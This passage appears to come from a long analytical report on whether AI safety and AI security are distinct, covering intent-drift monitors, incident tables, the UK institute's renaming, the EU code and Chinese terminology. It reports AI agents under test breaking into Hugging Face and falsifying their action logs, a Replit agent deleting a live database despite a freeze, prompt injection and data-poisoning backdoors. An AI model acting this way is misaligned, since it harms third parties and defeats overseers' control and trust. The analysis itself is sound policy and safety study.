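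The function C(*a*, *h*, P) equals 1 if the agent's action *a* in context *h* is consistent with the profile P, and 0 otherwise. An execution preserves intent if C equals 1 at every step; otherwise it is a case of "intent drift". An attack that the agent ignores therefore causes no drift, but an agent can drift without being attacked if it leaves its role. This definition treats integrity in the broad sense and gives an explicit standard for measuring it.

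Copty and colleagues tested whether a profile helps software to judge an agent's behaviour. They built 887 examples for 35 agents and used a classifier to sort them into legitimate requests, harmless requests outside the agent's job, deliberate attempts to repurpose the agent, and attacks. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right when it flags one. The average score over the four groups was 45 per cent when the classifier had only the agent's raw configuration and 79 per cent when it had a profile. The most striking rise was for harmless requests outside the agent's job, from 8 to 76 per cent.

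The examples were built from the same organisational, role and developer information as the profiles, which may have favoured the method. Its advantage was smaller on more than 10,000 recorded runs of AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection test in which the state of the simulated environment shows what the agent did. The measure there was the chance that the detector would rate a random bad run as more suspicious than a random good one.

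| What the detector was given | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the agent | 84.3% |
| The agent's raw configuration | 89.7% |
| The intent profile | 94.9% |

AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that looks for signs that somebody has hijacked an agent's goal, scored 90.9 per cent. So writing down what an agent is for helps to recognise when it has departed from that purpose. But these experiments covered unsuitable requests and planted instructions, and they don't show how well a profile would catch an agent that leaves its task unprompted, as OpenAI's agents did.

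### No specification is complete

A property of behaviour needs a specification of the right behaviour, and nobody can write a complete one. Jonsson and Olovsson assume that a complete specification exists, but call this an "unrealistic assumption". Copty and colleagues assume only that the policies supplied to their software are authentic, and admit that these may be incomplete or inconsistent.

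The gap matters because C has to be either 0 or 1, even for an action that the profile doesn't mention. If unmentioned actions are permitted, an agent can do something terrible that no one thought to prohibit and still preserve intent. If they are prohibited, the agent fails whenever it does something useful and new. A company could add a general clause, such as a ban on anything unethical, but somebody would still have to judge what is unethical.

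Defenders of the wider triad can reply that the old properties have the same weakness. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and a company has to decide who they are. Its access lists are often out of date, but that doesn't make confidentiality meaningless. Engineers can also enforce part of a specification without a complete one, as Replit did by keeping its agent out of the live database.

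This reply works well for prohibitions on particular actions, but less well for the insecure-code model, whose misconduct was in its opinions and advice on subjects far from programming. An access list is shorter than a description of everything a model ought not to say. Even with a clear standard, engineers can rarely prove that a model meets it. Vassilev and colleagues report that mathematical verification is so costly that engineers mostly use it where regulators require it, and that researchers have not yet made it work for today's large models.

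Testing takes fewer resources but can mislead. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that properties defined by a system's observed inputs and outputs cannot fully capture whether an AI agent is trustworthy. Dubiński and colleagues' models, for example, would have passed a test made up of plain questions.

### Owners, users and the public

Even with a complete specification, someone would have to decide what it says. Vassilev and colleagues protect the restrictions imposed by the system's owner. Copty and colleagues put the organisation first and leave out the user, whose request may be mistaken or malicious. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a goal called "contextual security", which requires an agent's actions to stay aligned with the user's intent. Two proposals that both rely on "intent" therefore disagree about whose intent counts.

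In the Replit deletion, Lemkin was a user, so his eleven orders to stop changing things were not part of the trusted specification as Copty and colleagues define it. Whether the agent drifted therefore depends on what Replit had told it. If Replit had set no rule about live data, the agent could have destroyed its customer's records while preserving intent. By the standard of contextual security, however, it failed as soon as it broke the freeze.

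In the case of the dating apps, the studio was the organisation, the developer and the user, and Claude played the invented people as instructed, so every party with authority over the agent was satisfied. The customers paying to talk to these characters had no say in the specification. Organisational intent includes legal obligations, so a profile that honestly reflected consumer law might have prohibited the deception, but the studio would have written that profile.

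The best reply is that security has always protected somebody's policy, and an engineer only needs to say whose. A company's files are confidential with respect to an access list that the company drew up. An engineer can likewise report that an agent behaves as its owner intends, or as its user intends, and let readers decide which they care about. This makes the property precise, but security would then cover only part of safety. The public's interest would have to enter through law or through the model's developer. A developer couldn't simply write in the right values either, because there is no worldwide agreement on what they are, as Huang (2024) points out in a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

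### The cases and the properties

In the table, "the system" means the AI product and any data its user lets it handle, unless a cell mentions another organisation. "Integrity" has its narrow sense, and "behaviour" means conduct that the developer or operator would accept.

| Case | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Added properties | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's use of Claude | Disputed | Held | Held | Misuse restrictions failed; authenticity disputed | Failed |
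| EchoLeak, in an attacker's hands | Failed | Disputed | Held | Accountability failed; authenticity disputed | Failed |
| The 250 planted documents, from a real attacker | Held | Disputed | Failed when the trigger appeared | None clearly failed | Failed |
| The model trained on insecure code | Held | Held | Held | None clearly failed | Failed |
| The postmark-mcp package | Failed | Disputed | Held | Authenticity failed | Disputed |
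| The Replit deletion | Held | Disputed | Failed | Accountability failed | Failed |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Failed at Hugging Face | Failed at both companies | Failed at OpenAI | Accountability failed; non-repudiation disputed | Failed |

The disputes over integrity mostly come from the word "unauthorised", which doesn't fit changes that a poisoner makes to their own web pages or a developer makes to their own npm package. The Replit agent's access settings let it change the database, but Lemkin had forbidden it to, so whether the change was unauthorised depends on whether authority comes from access settings or from instructions. NIST's vulnerability database records no loss of integrity for EchoLeak, but its taxonomy of attacks on AI lists indirect prompt injection, the method EchoLeak used, as an integrity violation.

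It is disputed whether Claude's use in the GTG-1002 attacks was a confidentiality failure, because Claude revealed nothing it was supposed to keep secret and the victims' files were never in Anthropic's care. It counts as one only by Jonsson and Olovsson's wider definition, under which a system should refuse its service to people who abuse it.

It is disputed whether two of the cases count as failures of authenticity. The GTG-1002 operators pretended to be legitimate security testers, and an EchoLeak attack would pass off a stranger's instructions as the user's. Both involve deception about who is speaking, but Ghosh and colleagues illustrate authenticity with an agent's identity, not a person's. The postmark-mcp package is a clearer case because it carried the name of a company that had nothing to do with it.

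Accountability, in the sense of control, failed at Replit, where the agent ignored the freeze, and at OpenAI, which didn't know for a week that its agents had attacked anyone. Non-repudiation is harder to judge. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in the record of their actions, but enough of the record survived for METR and OpenAI to reconstruct most of the attack.

Whether behaviour failed with postmark-mcp depends, once again, on whether the system includes the tool.

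### If every failure is an integrity failure

The final column shows why many security engineers resist the change. Behaviour failed in almost every row, so knowing that it failed is little help in working out what happened. If integrity took on its broad meaning, that column would replace the narrow integrity column, and "a loss of integrity" would describe a poisoned model, a deleted database and a car that doesn't see a pedestrian. Critics of Parker's hexad complained that the triad already covered his additions. Broad integrity would cover the whole triad, because a system that leaks a secret or goes offline is also failing to do what it is meant to do.

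Supporters can answer that these categories never sorted cases neatly. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, since an attacker can use it against any of them. The properties work more like a checklist, and a longer one leads reviewers to check more. Reviewers who checked only for breaches of secrecy, tampering and downtime would have passed the insecure-code model, but also checking how it behaves could have caught the problem.

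That is a good reason to add behaviour to the list, but not to fold it into integrity. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* keeps the triad and names each new kind of integrity separately, which preserves information that a single broad term would lose. Suppose a company's model starts giving dangerous advice. If staff report only that integrity has failed, their colleagues may spend a week looking for an intruder. If staff instead report that the behaviour is wrong although nobody has tampered with the weights, their colleagues know to check the data the company chose.

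## How governments use the two words: a renamed institute, a European code and a Chinese term

When a government puts "safety" or "security" in the name of an institute or the title of a code, its choice of word affects which risks officials study and what companies have to report to them.

### Britain renames its institute

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the first global AI Safety Summit, to test the most advanced AI models. The institute is not a regulator. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), puts both safety and security in scope and gives working definitions, while noting that people disagree about the terms. AI safety is "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental, and of any kind from physical to economic. AI security means protecting AI models and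 systems "from attacks by malicious actors" that may disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them.

These are close to the directional definitions, as Qi and colleagues noticed. Harm from AI is a matter of safety, and attacks on AI are a matter of security. Safety covers harm that is "deliberate or accidental", so the fraudster who used a chatbot to cheat pensioners is a safety case. AI security requires a malicious actor, so the storm that cuts the power to a data centre falls under neither definition. Jailbreaks are also hard to place. The operators of GTG-1002 were malicious, but they didn't disrupt, damage or steal Claude, or get it to leak anything about itself.

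The UK government used the words in the same way when it consulted on rules for protecting AI from hackers. In *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, it said it was mainly concerned with cyber security risks "to AI", rather than with safety or the cyber security risks "that stem from AI", such as a model that helps a hacker.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and work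 with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee with more detail. The institute would test models wherever they came from, open or closed, and his department would deal with bias through other programmes. He also warned that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves".

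The table compares these statements with the four priorities for testing that the government had set in 2023.

| Priority in 2023 | Position in February 2025 | By direction | By intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that help people build weapons, hack or spread disinformation | The main focus, with a new team for criminal misuse | Safety | Security |
| Effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy | No focus on bias or freedom of speech | Safety | Mostly safety |
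| Weak safeguards and poorly protected model weights | Not singled out | Mostly security | Security |
| Loss of human control over AI | A risk that Britain "cannot afford to ignore" | Safety | Safety, unless the model counts as an adversary |

The risks that Kyle emphasised are those that a government would regard as serious crimes or as threats to the country. "Security" in the new name means national security and the fight against crime. The direction of harm doesn't explain his choice, because helping to build a weapon, giving biased advice and escaping human control are all harms that AI does to the world, and of these he dropped only biased advice. Intent doesn't explain it either, because a model may escape control without any malicious person being involved. By the government's own definitions of 2023, most work on the risks he kept is AI safety.

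Several critics objected to the change, including the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, argued that the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about the pilot, and gave the example of an AI system that malfunctions while running a power grid. Kyle's letter partly addresses this objection, since it mentions risks from the models themselves as AI spreads through critical infrastructure, but the public announcement had left those risks out.

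UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained of a pivot from "safety" towards "national security". The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from the American research group AI Now Institute, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory and warned that advanced models have cyber vulnerabilities that could threaten national security if the armed forces rely on them. AI Now was using "security" to mean protecting the system from the world, while the policy it criticised used the word to mean national security.

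Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, in which bias was one of the priorities, unless the institute had already done little work on bias.

The institute's publications since then cover more than the new name suggests. In October 2025 its researchers and others reported that 250 planted documents can give a model a backdoor, which is an AI security problem as the government defined the term in 2023. In a report that December, quoted in the Wikipedia article *AI Security Institute*, the institute found that AI systems were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work. That finding matters mainly for misuse. The two publications show that the institute still studies harm in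 both directions, though not how it divides its budget. Its official page now gives its mission as helping governments understand "the risks posed by advanced AI", wording that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

The name "Security" makes it easier for the institute to work with interior and defence ministries, which know how to deal with a security body. It also avoids an association with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in America that, the Center for AI Policy noted, some people had come to include in "AI safety". The work on bias has fared worse. Kyle had assigned it to his own department, and in July 2026 the government split that department's functions among others. *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet, lists the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, but lists no new department for the work on bias.

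The new name has also misled policy analysts. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes the renaming as reflecting a "broader mandate" that covers both safety and security. But the institute had covered both since 2023, and Kyle had presented the change as a sharper focus.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security."

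### Europe puts both words in one heading

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale harm. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, released the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. One chapter is titled "Safety and Security". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

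Developers who sign the code write a single Safety and Security Framework and send the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they release a model. They also make one overall judgement about whether the model's risks are acceptable. The code separates safety from security only in the measures for reducing those risks, which it puts in two lists.

| | Safety mitigations | Security mitigations |
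|---|---|---|
| **Risks covered** | Systemic risks from the model in general | Risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access or theft of the model |
| **Measures** | Cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, opening access in stages | Cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that hold it |
| **Adversaries named** | People who jailbreak the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards | Outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors" |
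| **Exemptions** | None stated | Models weaker than one that anybody can download |

The code treats how a model behaves as safety and who can get hold of it as security. It doesn't divide the two by intent, since both lists name adversaries. Under the code, resistance to jailbreaks is part of a good safety mitigation, whereas Qi and colleagues count a jailbreak as a security failure. Limiting access to vetted users also counts as safety, although access control is one of the oldest tools in computer security.

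The exemption shows that the code treats security as a means to safety. A company whose second-rate model is stolen may lose a great deal of money, but the thief gains nothing dangerous that he couldn't have downloaded, so the code doesn't require the company to protect it. For the same reason, the security duties end when a developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Security engineers usually protect an asset because its owner values it, whereas the code requires developers to protect weights because a thief could use them to harm the public.

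Qi and colleagues had worried that policymakers who heard "AI safety" would leave out protection against attackers. Putting both words in the heading makes that less likely. The separate lists also suit the way companies work, because the people who train a model can take one and the people who guard the servers can take the other.

Cases that involve neither theft nor a misbehaving user are harder to find in the European code's safety and security chapter. In EchoLeak, the attacker would have sent an email to somebody else's assistant. Developers can treat resistance to such emails as a safety mitigation, but the code's examples of pressure from adversaries are jailbreaking and retraining. The code includes data poisoning among the things to look for when assessing risk, and lists the remedy, cleaning the training data, as a safety measure. The chapter also covers models rather than complete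 AI products, although signatories agree to consider the other software that people may connect to a model.

The Hugging Face break-in fits the headings even less well. The security commitment covers people gaining unauthorised access to a model, but in this case OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to other people's computers. That puts the break-in under safety, although most of OpenAI's repairs were security engineering. A company could also count its own model among the "other expected threat actors" and defend its servers against that model.

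### What the AI Office has asked

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models through requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It sent its first requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, gives 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other concerned the safety and security of models, independent outside testing, and monitoring after release. In this second set, the AI Office asked about protecting models against "physical, human and AI-related risks",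 so its idea of a threat to a model includes more than thieves and spies.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said that the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, connects these requests to the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three breaches. The office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether Virkkunen was referring to the August requests or a later round.

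Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some say that it covers only models already on the market, and that the agents were taking part in tests. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

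In the official's answer, a model's behaviour inside the test environment is the developer's concern, and the law applies only once harm occurs outside it. This depends on a boundary, as the directional distinction does. The lawyers' objection seems stronger for OpenAI's research model, which was never meant for release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Both companies have also signed the code, which commits them to managing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the code is voluntary, so that commitment doesn't settle what the Act covers.

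This argument has not visibly involved the question of whether the break-in was a safety or a security matter. The AI Office can ask about both in one letter because the duties behind both lists come from the same article of the Act.

### One word in Chinese

Punto Informatico, an Italian news site, says the requests concern *sicurezza*, which can mean either safety or security. The Center for AI Policy says English is one of the few languages with separate words for the two. In Chinese, *anquan* covers both, so the usual translations of Britain's AI Safety Institute and AI Security Institute would be the same.

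Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's school of cyber science, wants Chinese engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. He argues that using *anquan* for both makes some sentences nearly impossible to write. For example, researchers who study how to assure safety and security together have to call it something like "*anquan*-*anquan* joint assurance". Engineers can specify "information *anquan*" or "network *anquan*", but they have no general word for security that also covers guarding a building or a supply chain.

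He illustrates the danger with a review of a self-driving car. The manufacturer claims to have dealt with every hazardous situation it has identified. An attacker could invalidate that claim by bypassing the check on software updates and installing one that changes how the car perceives objects. If the review documents call this an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, not who might attack the car or how the manufacturer verifies its updates.

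This is plausible, but Zhao invented the example and doesn't cite a real review that went wrong in this way. Having both words also didn't stop OpenAI's staff from letting a test continue after the security alarm of June 2026. A second word would remind reviewers to ask about attackers, though they could still overlook the answer.

Zhao also opens his proposal with the British renaming, as proof that English speakers don't treat the two words as interchangeable. It does prove that, but it fits poorly with the difference he wants to preserve. Under the directional distinction, which he accepts, a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon is a safety problem, whereas Kyle had put this kind of harm under "security".

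Of the three objections Zhao answers, he considers the strongest to be that it is too late to change the usage, because *anquan* is already fixed in laws, national standards, textbooks and professional qualifications. His proposal leaves those names unchanged. Authors would still cite China's Cybersecurity Law and standards by their official names, but use *anbao* in their own analysis, with a note at its first appearance. He also argues for starting soon, because the old usage does more damage as more forms and databases contain it. He expects *anbao* to spread if it proves useful and to disappear otherwise.

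Another objection is that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term. It suggests guards and diplomatic protection, as in the arrangements between China's embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and Chinese companies there. Zhao replies that computing borrowed "firewall" from building and "sandbox" from children's play. He prefers *anbao* to *anfang*, which makes people think of burglar alarms and video surveillance. He answers the objection that safety and security are too intertwined to separate by saying that engineers need to tell them apart before they can study how they interact.

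China's policymakers divide AI risks in another way instead of separating safety from security. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2024, separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that arise when people use it. It classes biased output, model theft and poisoned training data as inherent risks. The second group includes the use of AI for cyberattacks and other crimes, and the possibility that AI will one day escape human control. A revised version in September 2025 added a third group for wider effects on society.

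The table applies the British definitions, the European code and the Chinese framework to the same five problems.

| Problem | UK definitions of 2023 | EU code | Chinese framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Security | Security mitigations | Inherent in the technology |
| An attacker poisons the training data | Security | Mostly safety mitigations | Inherent in the technology |
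| A model gives biased answers | Safety | Safety mitigations, if the risk is systemic | Inherent in the technology |
| A user jailbreaks a model to hack a company | Safety | Safety mitigations | Arises in use |
| Agents under test break into another company | Safety | Safety mitigations | Arises in use, although the agents were only being tested |

The Chinese division works well for a damaged model whose history nobody knows. The model trained on data with 250 planted documents and the model trained on insecure code both have an inherent fault, and an inspector can record this without finding out whether anyone caused it on purpose. Under the British definitions the inspector has to know, because planting the documents is an attack on AI and training on insecure code isn't.

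The same grouping makes it harder to see who should do the work. A ministry that gives "inherent risks" to one team will need people on it who can prevent theft with guards, locks and encryption, and others who can reduce bias with better data and testing. English readers may also misunderstand the framework, because its official translation uses "safety" in the title and so the theft of a model appears among the "inherent safety risks".

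## Whether the distinction can support two disciplines

An organisation that accepts the directional distinction still has to decide whether to hire one team or two. People who argue for two often treat three claims as one: that safety and security are different concepts, that they need different methods, and that they should be separate fields with their own training, funding and staff. None of these claims follows from another. For example, arson differs from an accidental fire, and investigating arson takes skills that an electrician doesn't need, but the same fire brigade puts out both.

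The examples of the pedestrian and the stolen weights show that the concepts differ, even if many real incidents involve both. It takes longer to answer whether the methods differ and whether safety and security should be separate fields.

### Averages and worst cases

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Zhao cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing standards, which defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk in this sense. Engineers estimate the probabilities from experience. For example, the record of a thousand pumps of one kind over ten years gives a fair idea of how often the next one will fail.

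Security engineers consider the worst an attacker could do. Qi and colleagues explain that accidental failures stay fairly stable over time, apart from rare surprises, while attackers change their methods and look for the weakest point. In machine learning, this difference leads to two calculations. Let L(θ, *x*) be the loss, which measures how badly a model with weights θ behaves on the input *x*.

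- For safety, developers look for the θ that gives the smallest average of L(θ, *x*) over the inputs they expect.
- For security, they look for the θ that gives the smallest maximum of L(θ, *x*) over the inputs an attacker could send.

Adversarial training follows the security calculation, because developers search for the most damaging inputs and train the model on them. A single failure slightly raises a safety engineer's estimate of risk, but it can defeat a security engineer's defence because an attacker can repeat it.

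Safety and security estimates of how often the same failure will happen can differ greatly. Qi and colleagues describe a failure that occurs once in a million ordinary uses, but that an attacker who knows the route can cause every time. If ordinary people use an assistant 200,000 times a day, they would encounter such a failure about once every five days on average.

| Who is using the assistant | Uses a day | Chance of failure per use | Expected failures a day |
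|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 |
| An attacker who guesses at random | 200 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002 |
| An attacker who knows the route | 200 | 1 | 200 |

Ordinary users trigger the failure about 73 times a year, which the company might accept if each failure is minor. It could check the rate by testing, but it would need about three million runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than one in a million. Those tests would be good evidence only about ordinary users. The attacker, who knows how to trigger the failure, accounts for one use in a thousand but causes a thousand times as many failures as everyone else together.

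The attacker who guesses would need a million attempts on average. At 200 a day, that would take almost 14 years, but a program making ten attempts a second would need about 28 hours. He has to succeed only once, because he can then repeat the failure at will or sell the method.

In practice, each field borrows from the other. No system could survive an attacker who can do anything, so security engineers have to set limits on the inputs and resources they assume an attacker has. Choosing those limits is partly a judgement about which attackers are likely. Safety engineers assume the worst about the surroundings when they define a hazard. They usually rate the hazard by the worst harm it could lead to, because they can seldom work out the whole range of outcomes.

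### Whether an attack has a probability

In 2017, international standards bodies were drafting a cybersecurity guide that adopted safety engineers' definition of risk. Ladkin (2017), in *The Notion of Security Risk*, objected that probability has no place in a definition of security risk. His example is a protective device that cuts off the current in a large building when it detects a leak. Experience may show that the device malfunctions once a year, and the safety analysis relies on that figure. But an intruder could break in through the building's smart meter and reprogram the device to malfunction today, then do the same to its replacement tomorrow. Malfunctions would then be 365 times as frequent, even though the engineers were right about the hardware.

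Ladkin argues that no engineering concept can estimate when someone will exploit a vulnerability, since that may depend on whether somebody with the means to attack has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something. He proposes recording how few barriers remain between a vulnerability and its use, on a five-level scale.

1. Nobody knows of the vulnerability.
2. Somebody knows of it, but nobody has an exploit, meaning a working way to use it.
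3. An exploit exists.
4. There is also a way to get the exploit into the system.
5. The exploit is inside the system and only has to run.

An engineer combines the level with the severity of the harm and notes whether the attack needs a person to trigger it. For attacks that use only the services a system offers to outsiders, the scale stops at level 3, because nobody has to install anything. EchoLeak therefore reached level 3, the top of its scale, as soon as Aim Security had an email that worked. A model with a planted backdoor is at level 5 on the day its training ends. Neither rating requires guessing when somebody will attack.

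People who estimate security risk can reply that crowds are easier to predict than individuals. A burglar's motives are as obscure as those of Ladkin's jilted hacker, yet insurers price burglary from past rates. FAIR, a method for quantifying information risk (Johnson (2020) reproduces its scheme in *Assuring Safety and Security*), separates how often losses occur from how large they are, and divides the frequency into how often attackers try and how often they succeed. Gray Swan's benchmark, which gave Claude Opus 5 a failure rate of 0.2 per cent per attempt, measures the attackers' success rate directly. Ladkin concedes that engineers might estimate how many undiscovered vulnerabilities a system has, much as they estimate undiscovered bugs.

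The weakest part of the estimate is how often attackers will try. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, point out that this frequency changes when a vulnerability becomes public, when a patch appears, and even with the time of day, so historical records are less useful for predicting it. The frequency of attacks also depends on how much attackers stand to gain, whereas safety engineers multiply likelihood by consequence on the assumption that the two are independent. If a company raises its payment agent's limit from $1,000 to $10,000, the largest accidental loss grows tenfold, but accidents become no more frequent. If the higher limit also attracts three times as many attackers, the expected loss from attacks could grow thirtyfold.

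Ladkin is right that the safety formula doesn't carry over to security unchanged, and a single publication may make an estimate of this year's attacks useless. But a company with fifty level-3 vulnerabilities of equal severity has to fix one first, and it makes sense to ask which one attackers are using.

Probability is also hard to apply in AI safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, explains that hardware fails at random, from wear or radiation, whereas software fails systematically. A design mistake causes the same failure whenever the conditions for it arise. Software safety engineers therefore rely more on rigorous development than on failure rates. Khlaaf argues that even rigorous development doesn't help much with an AI model, because the model's design determines how it learns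 but not what it learns.

Developers can run a model a million times and count the failures, which nobody can do with an aircraft, but the count holds only for that version of the model, with those tools, on that kind of request. So the contrast between safety as a probabilistic discipline and security as a worst-case discipline is much less clear for AI than for pump failures and burglaries, where it is fairly clear.

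### The case for keeping the fields apart

The two traditions still teach different skills. The table draws on Zhao's comparison of safety and security engineering.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **What engineers list first** | Hazards and the accidents they could lead to | Assets and the people who might attack them |
| **Typical methods** | Fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of faults; analysis of what happens when each part fails | Attack trees, which map the steps towards an attacker's goal; penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in |
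| **Typical evidence** | Failure rates; the share of hazards that the design covers | Attack paths that the design blocks; the handling of known vulnerabilities |

Lin and colleagues add that separate fields help funders decide how much to spend on accidents and how much on attacks. Regulators could likewise write safety rules about testing before release and security rules about cyber defences and incident response.

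The two fields also need different practices for sharing information. Safety engineers share reports of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them, but a security team that describes an attack in progress may teach others how to carry it out, as Menon and Vidalis note. According to Qi and colleagues, the United States often found it more feasible to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because sharing security techniques could reveal weaknesses in its own defences.

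Courts may treat AI safety and AI security separately even if engineers combine them. Qi and colleagues call liability for AI a murky area, but they think an American company with no guardrails could be liable when its model does harm. If the company had followed best practice and an attacker got past its guardrails, a court might decide that the attacker's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm.

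Zhao's main argument concerns assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system has some property, with the evidence set out for reviewers to challenge. Specialists call a fact that would overturn such an argument a defeater. The false update in his self-driving car example is a defeater for a safety claim, but reviewers who keep safety and security claims apart can see that they need security evidence to answer it. Zhao similarly interprets the specialists' slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" to mean that a security problem can defeat a safety argument, which engineers can express only if they have separate concepts of safety and security.

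This is a good argument for using separate terms and making separate sets of claims, but a weaker one for having two professions, since one engineer can write both sets of claims and know which evidence supports each.

### What two American programmes left between them

Research funders in the United States have tried to separate safety cleanly from security. The National Science Foundation's programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, covered robustness, resilience to rare but serious events, safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings, and reliability under uncertainty and human error. It excluded adversaries, which DARPA covered through Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD).

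The split spares each agency from judging work outside its expertise, but some useful research belongs to both halves. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Hendrycks and Dietterich that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made image classifiers considerably better at coping with common, accidental corruption of the picture. Someone who judges defences by the worst case would discard this one as broken. A safety programme that rules out work on adversaries might never consider it, because it was designed to stop attackers.

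The overly trusting assistant falls into the same gap. A researcher might want to know whether one kind of training stops it from obeying both misaddressed emails and planted ones. Misaddressed emails test reliability under human error, which suits the National Science Foundation, while planted emails involve deception, which suits DARPA. The study needs both because its main interest is the comparison. It could still be funded, since researchers can apply to two agencies and officials may read their own rules generously, but studying a fault in a single model would take extra work.

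Models that act against their own developers are even harder to assign to one discipline. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were both the learning systems under study and, in a sense, the adversaries.

### Whether one field can contain the other

Khlaaf accepts the directional definitions and thinks engineers should use the terms precisely, but she says that safety frameworks "can often subsume threat models", because a threat can count as one type of hazard. An analyst who starts with the hazard "the assistant sends a confidential file to an outsider" can list a planted instruction, a misaddressed request, and two customers with similar names as causes, while one who starts with attackers will find only the planted instruction.

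She also argues that security methods are unsuitable for measuring the harm a system does. Threat modelling is meant to protect a system from its environment, and the scores that security staff assign, which she calls subjective, rate vulnerabilities. Such scores would be useless for the dating apps that ran on Claude, because the harm came from a model working as intended and there was no vulnerability to rate.

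Safety analysis can therefore include a list of attacks, but ranking them is harder. Khlaaf's framework multiplies each hazard's probability by its severity, and she acknowledges that determining these probabilities for AI models is still an open problem. For attacks, Ladkin's objection also applies.

Organisations that could include security under safety also tend to overlook it. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage risk, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to do so. Similarly, Qi and colleagues found that a 2023 report on Meta's Llama models uses the word "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, never in the sense of AI security.

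Some security specialists hold the opposite view, that AI security contains AI safety, a definition Qi and colleagues attribute to Thacker (2023). This view has some appeal because an attacker who controls a system can undo every safety measure in it. But this makes security a precondition for safety, which does not mean that security contains safety. For example, a car that hackers cannot break into may still fail to recognise a pedestrian.

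Anyone merging the two disciplines also has to decide which kind of safety they mean. Khlaaf complains that many AI researchers equate safety with alignment, which is making a system do what people intend. To a safety engineer, doing what people intend is a requirement like any other, and meeting it may cause harm. Her example is a self-driving car that is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement while breaking the second.

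### One argument for all the safeguards

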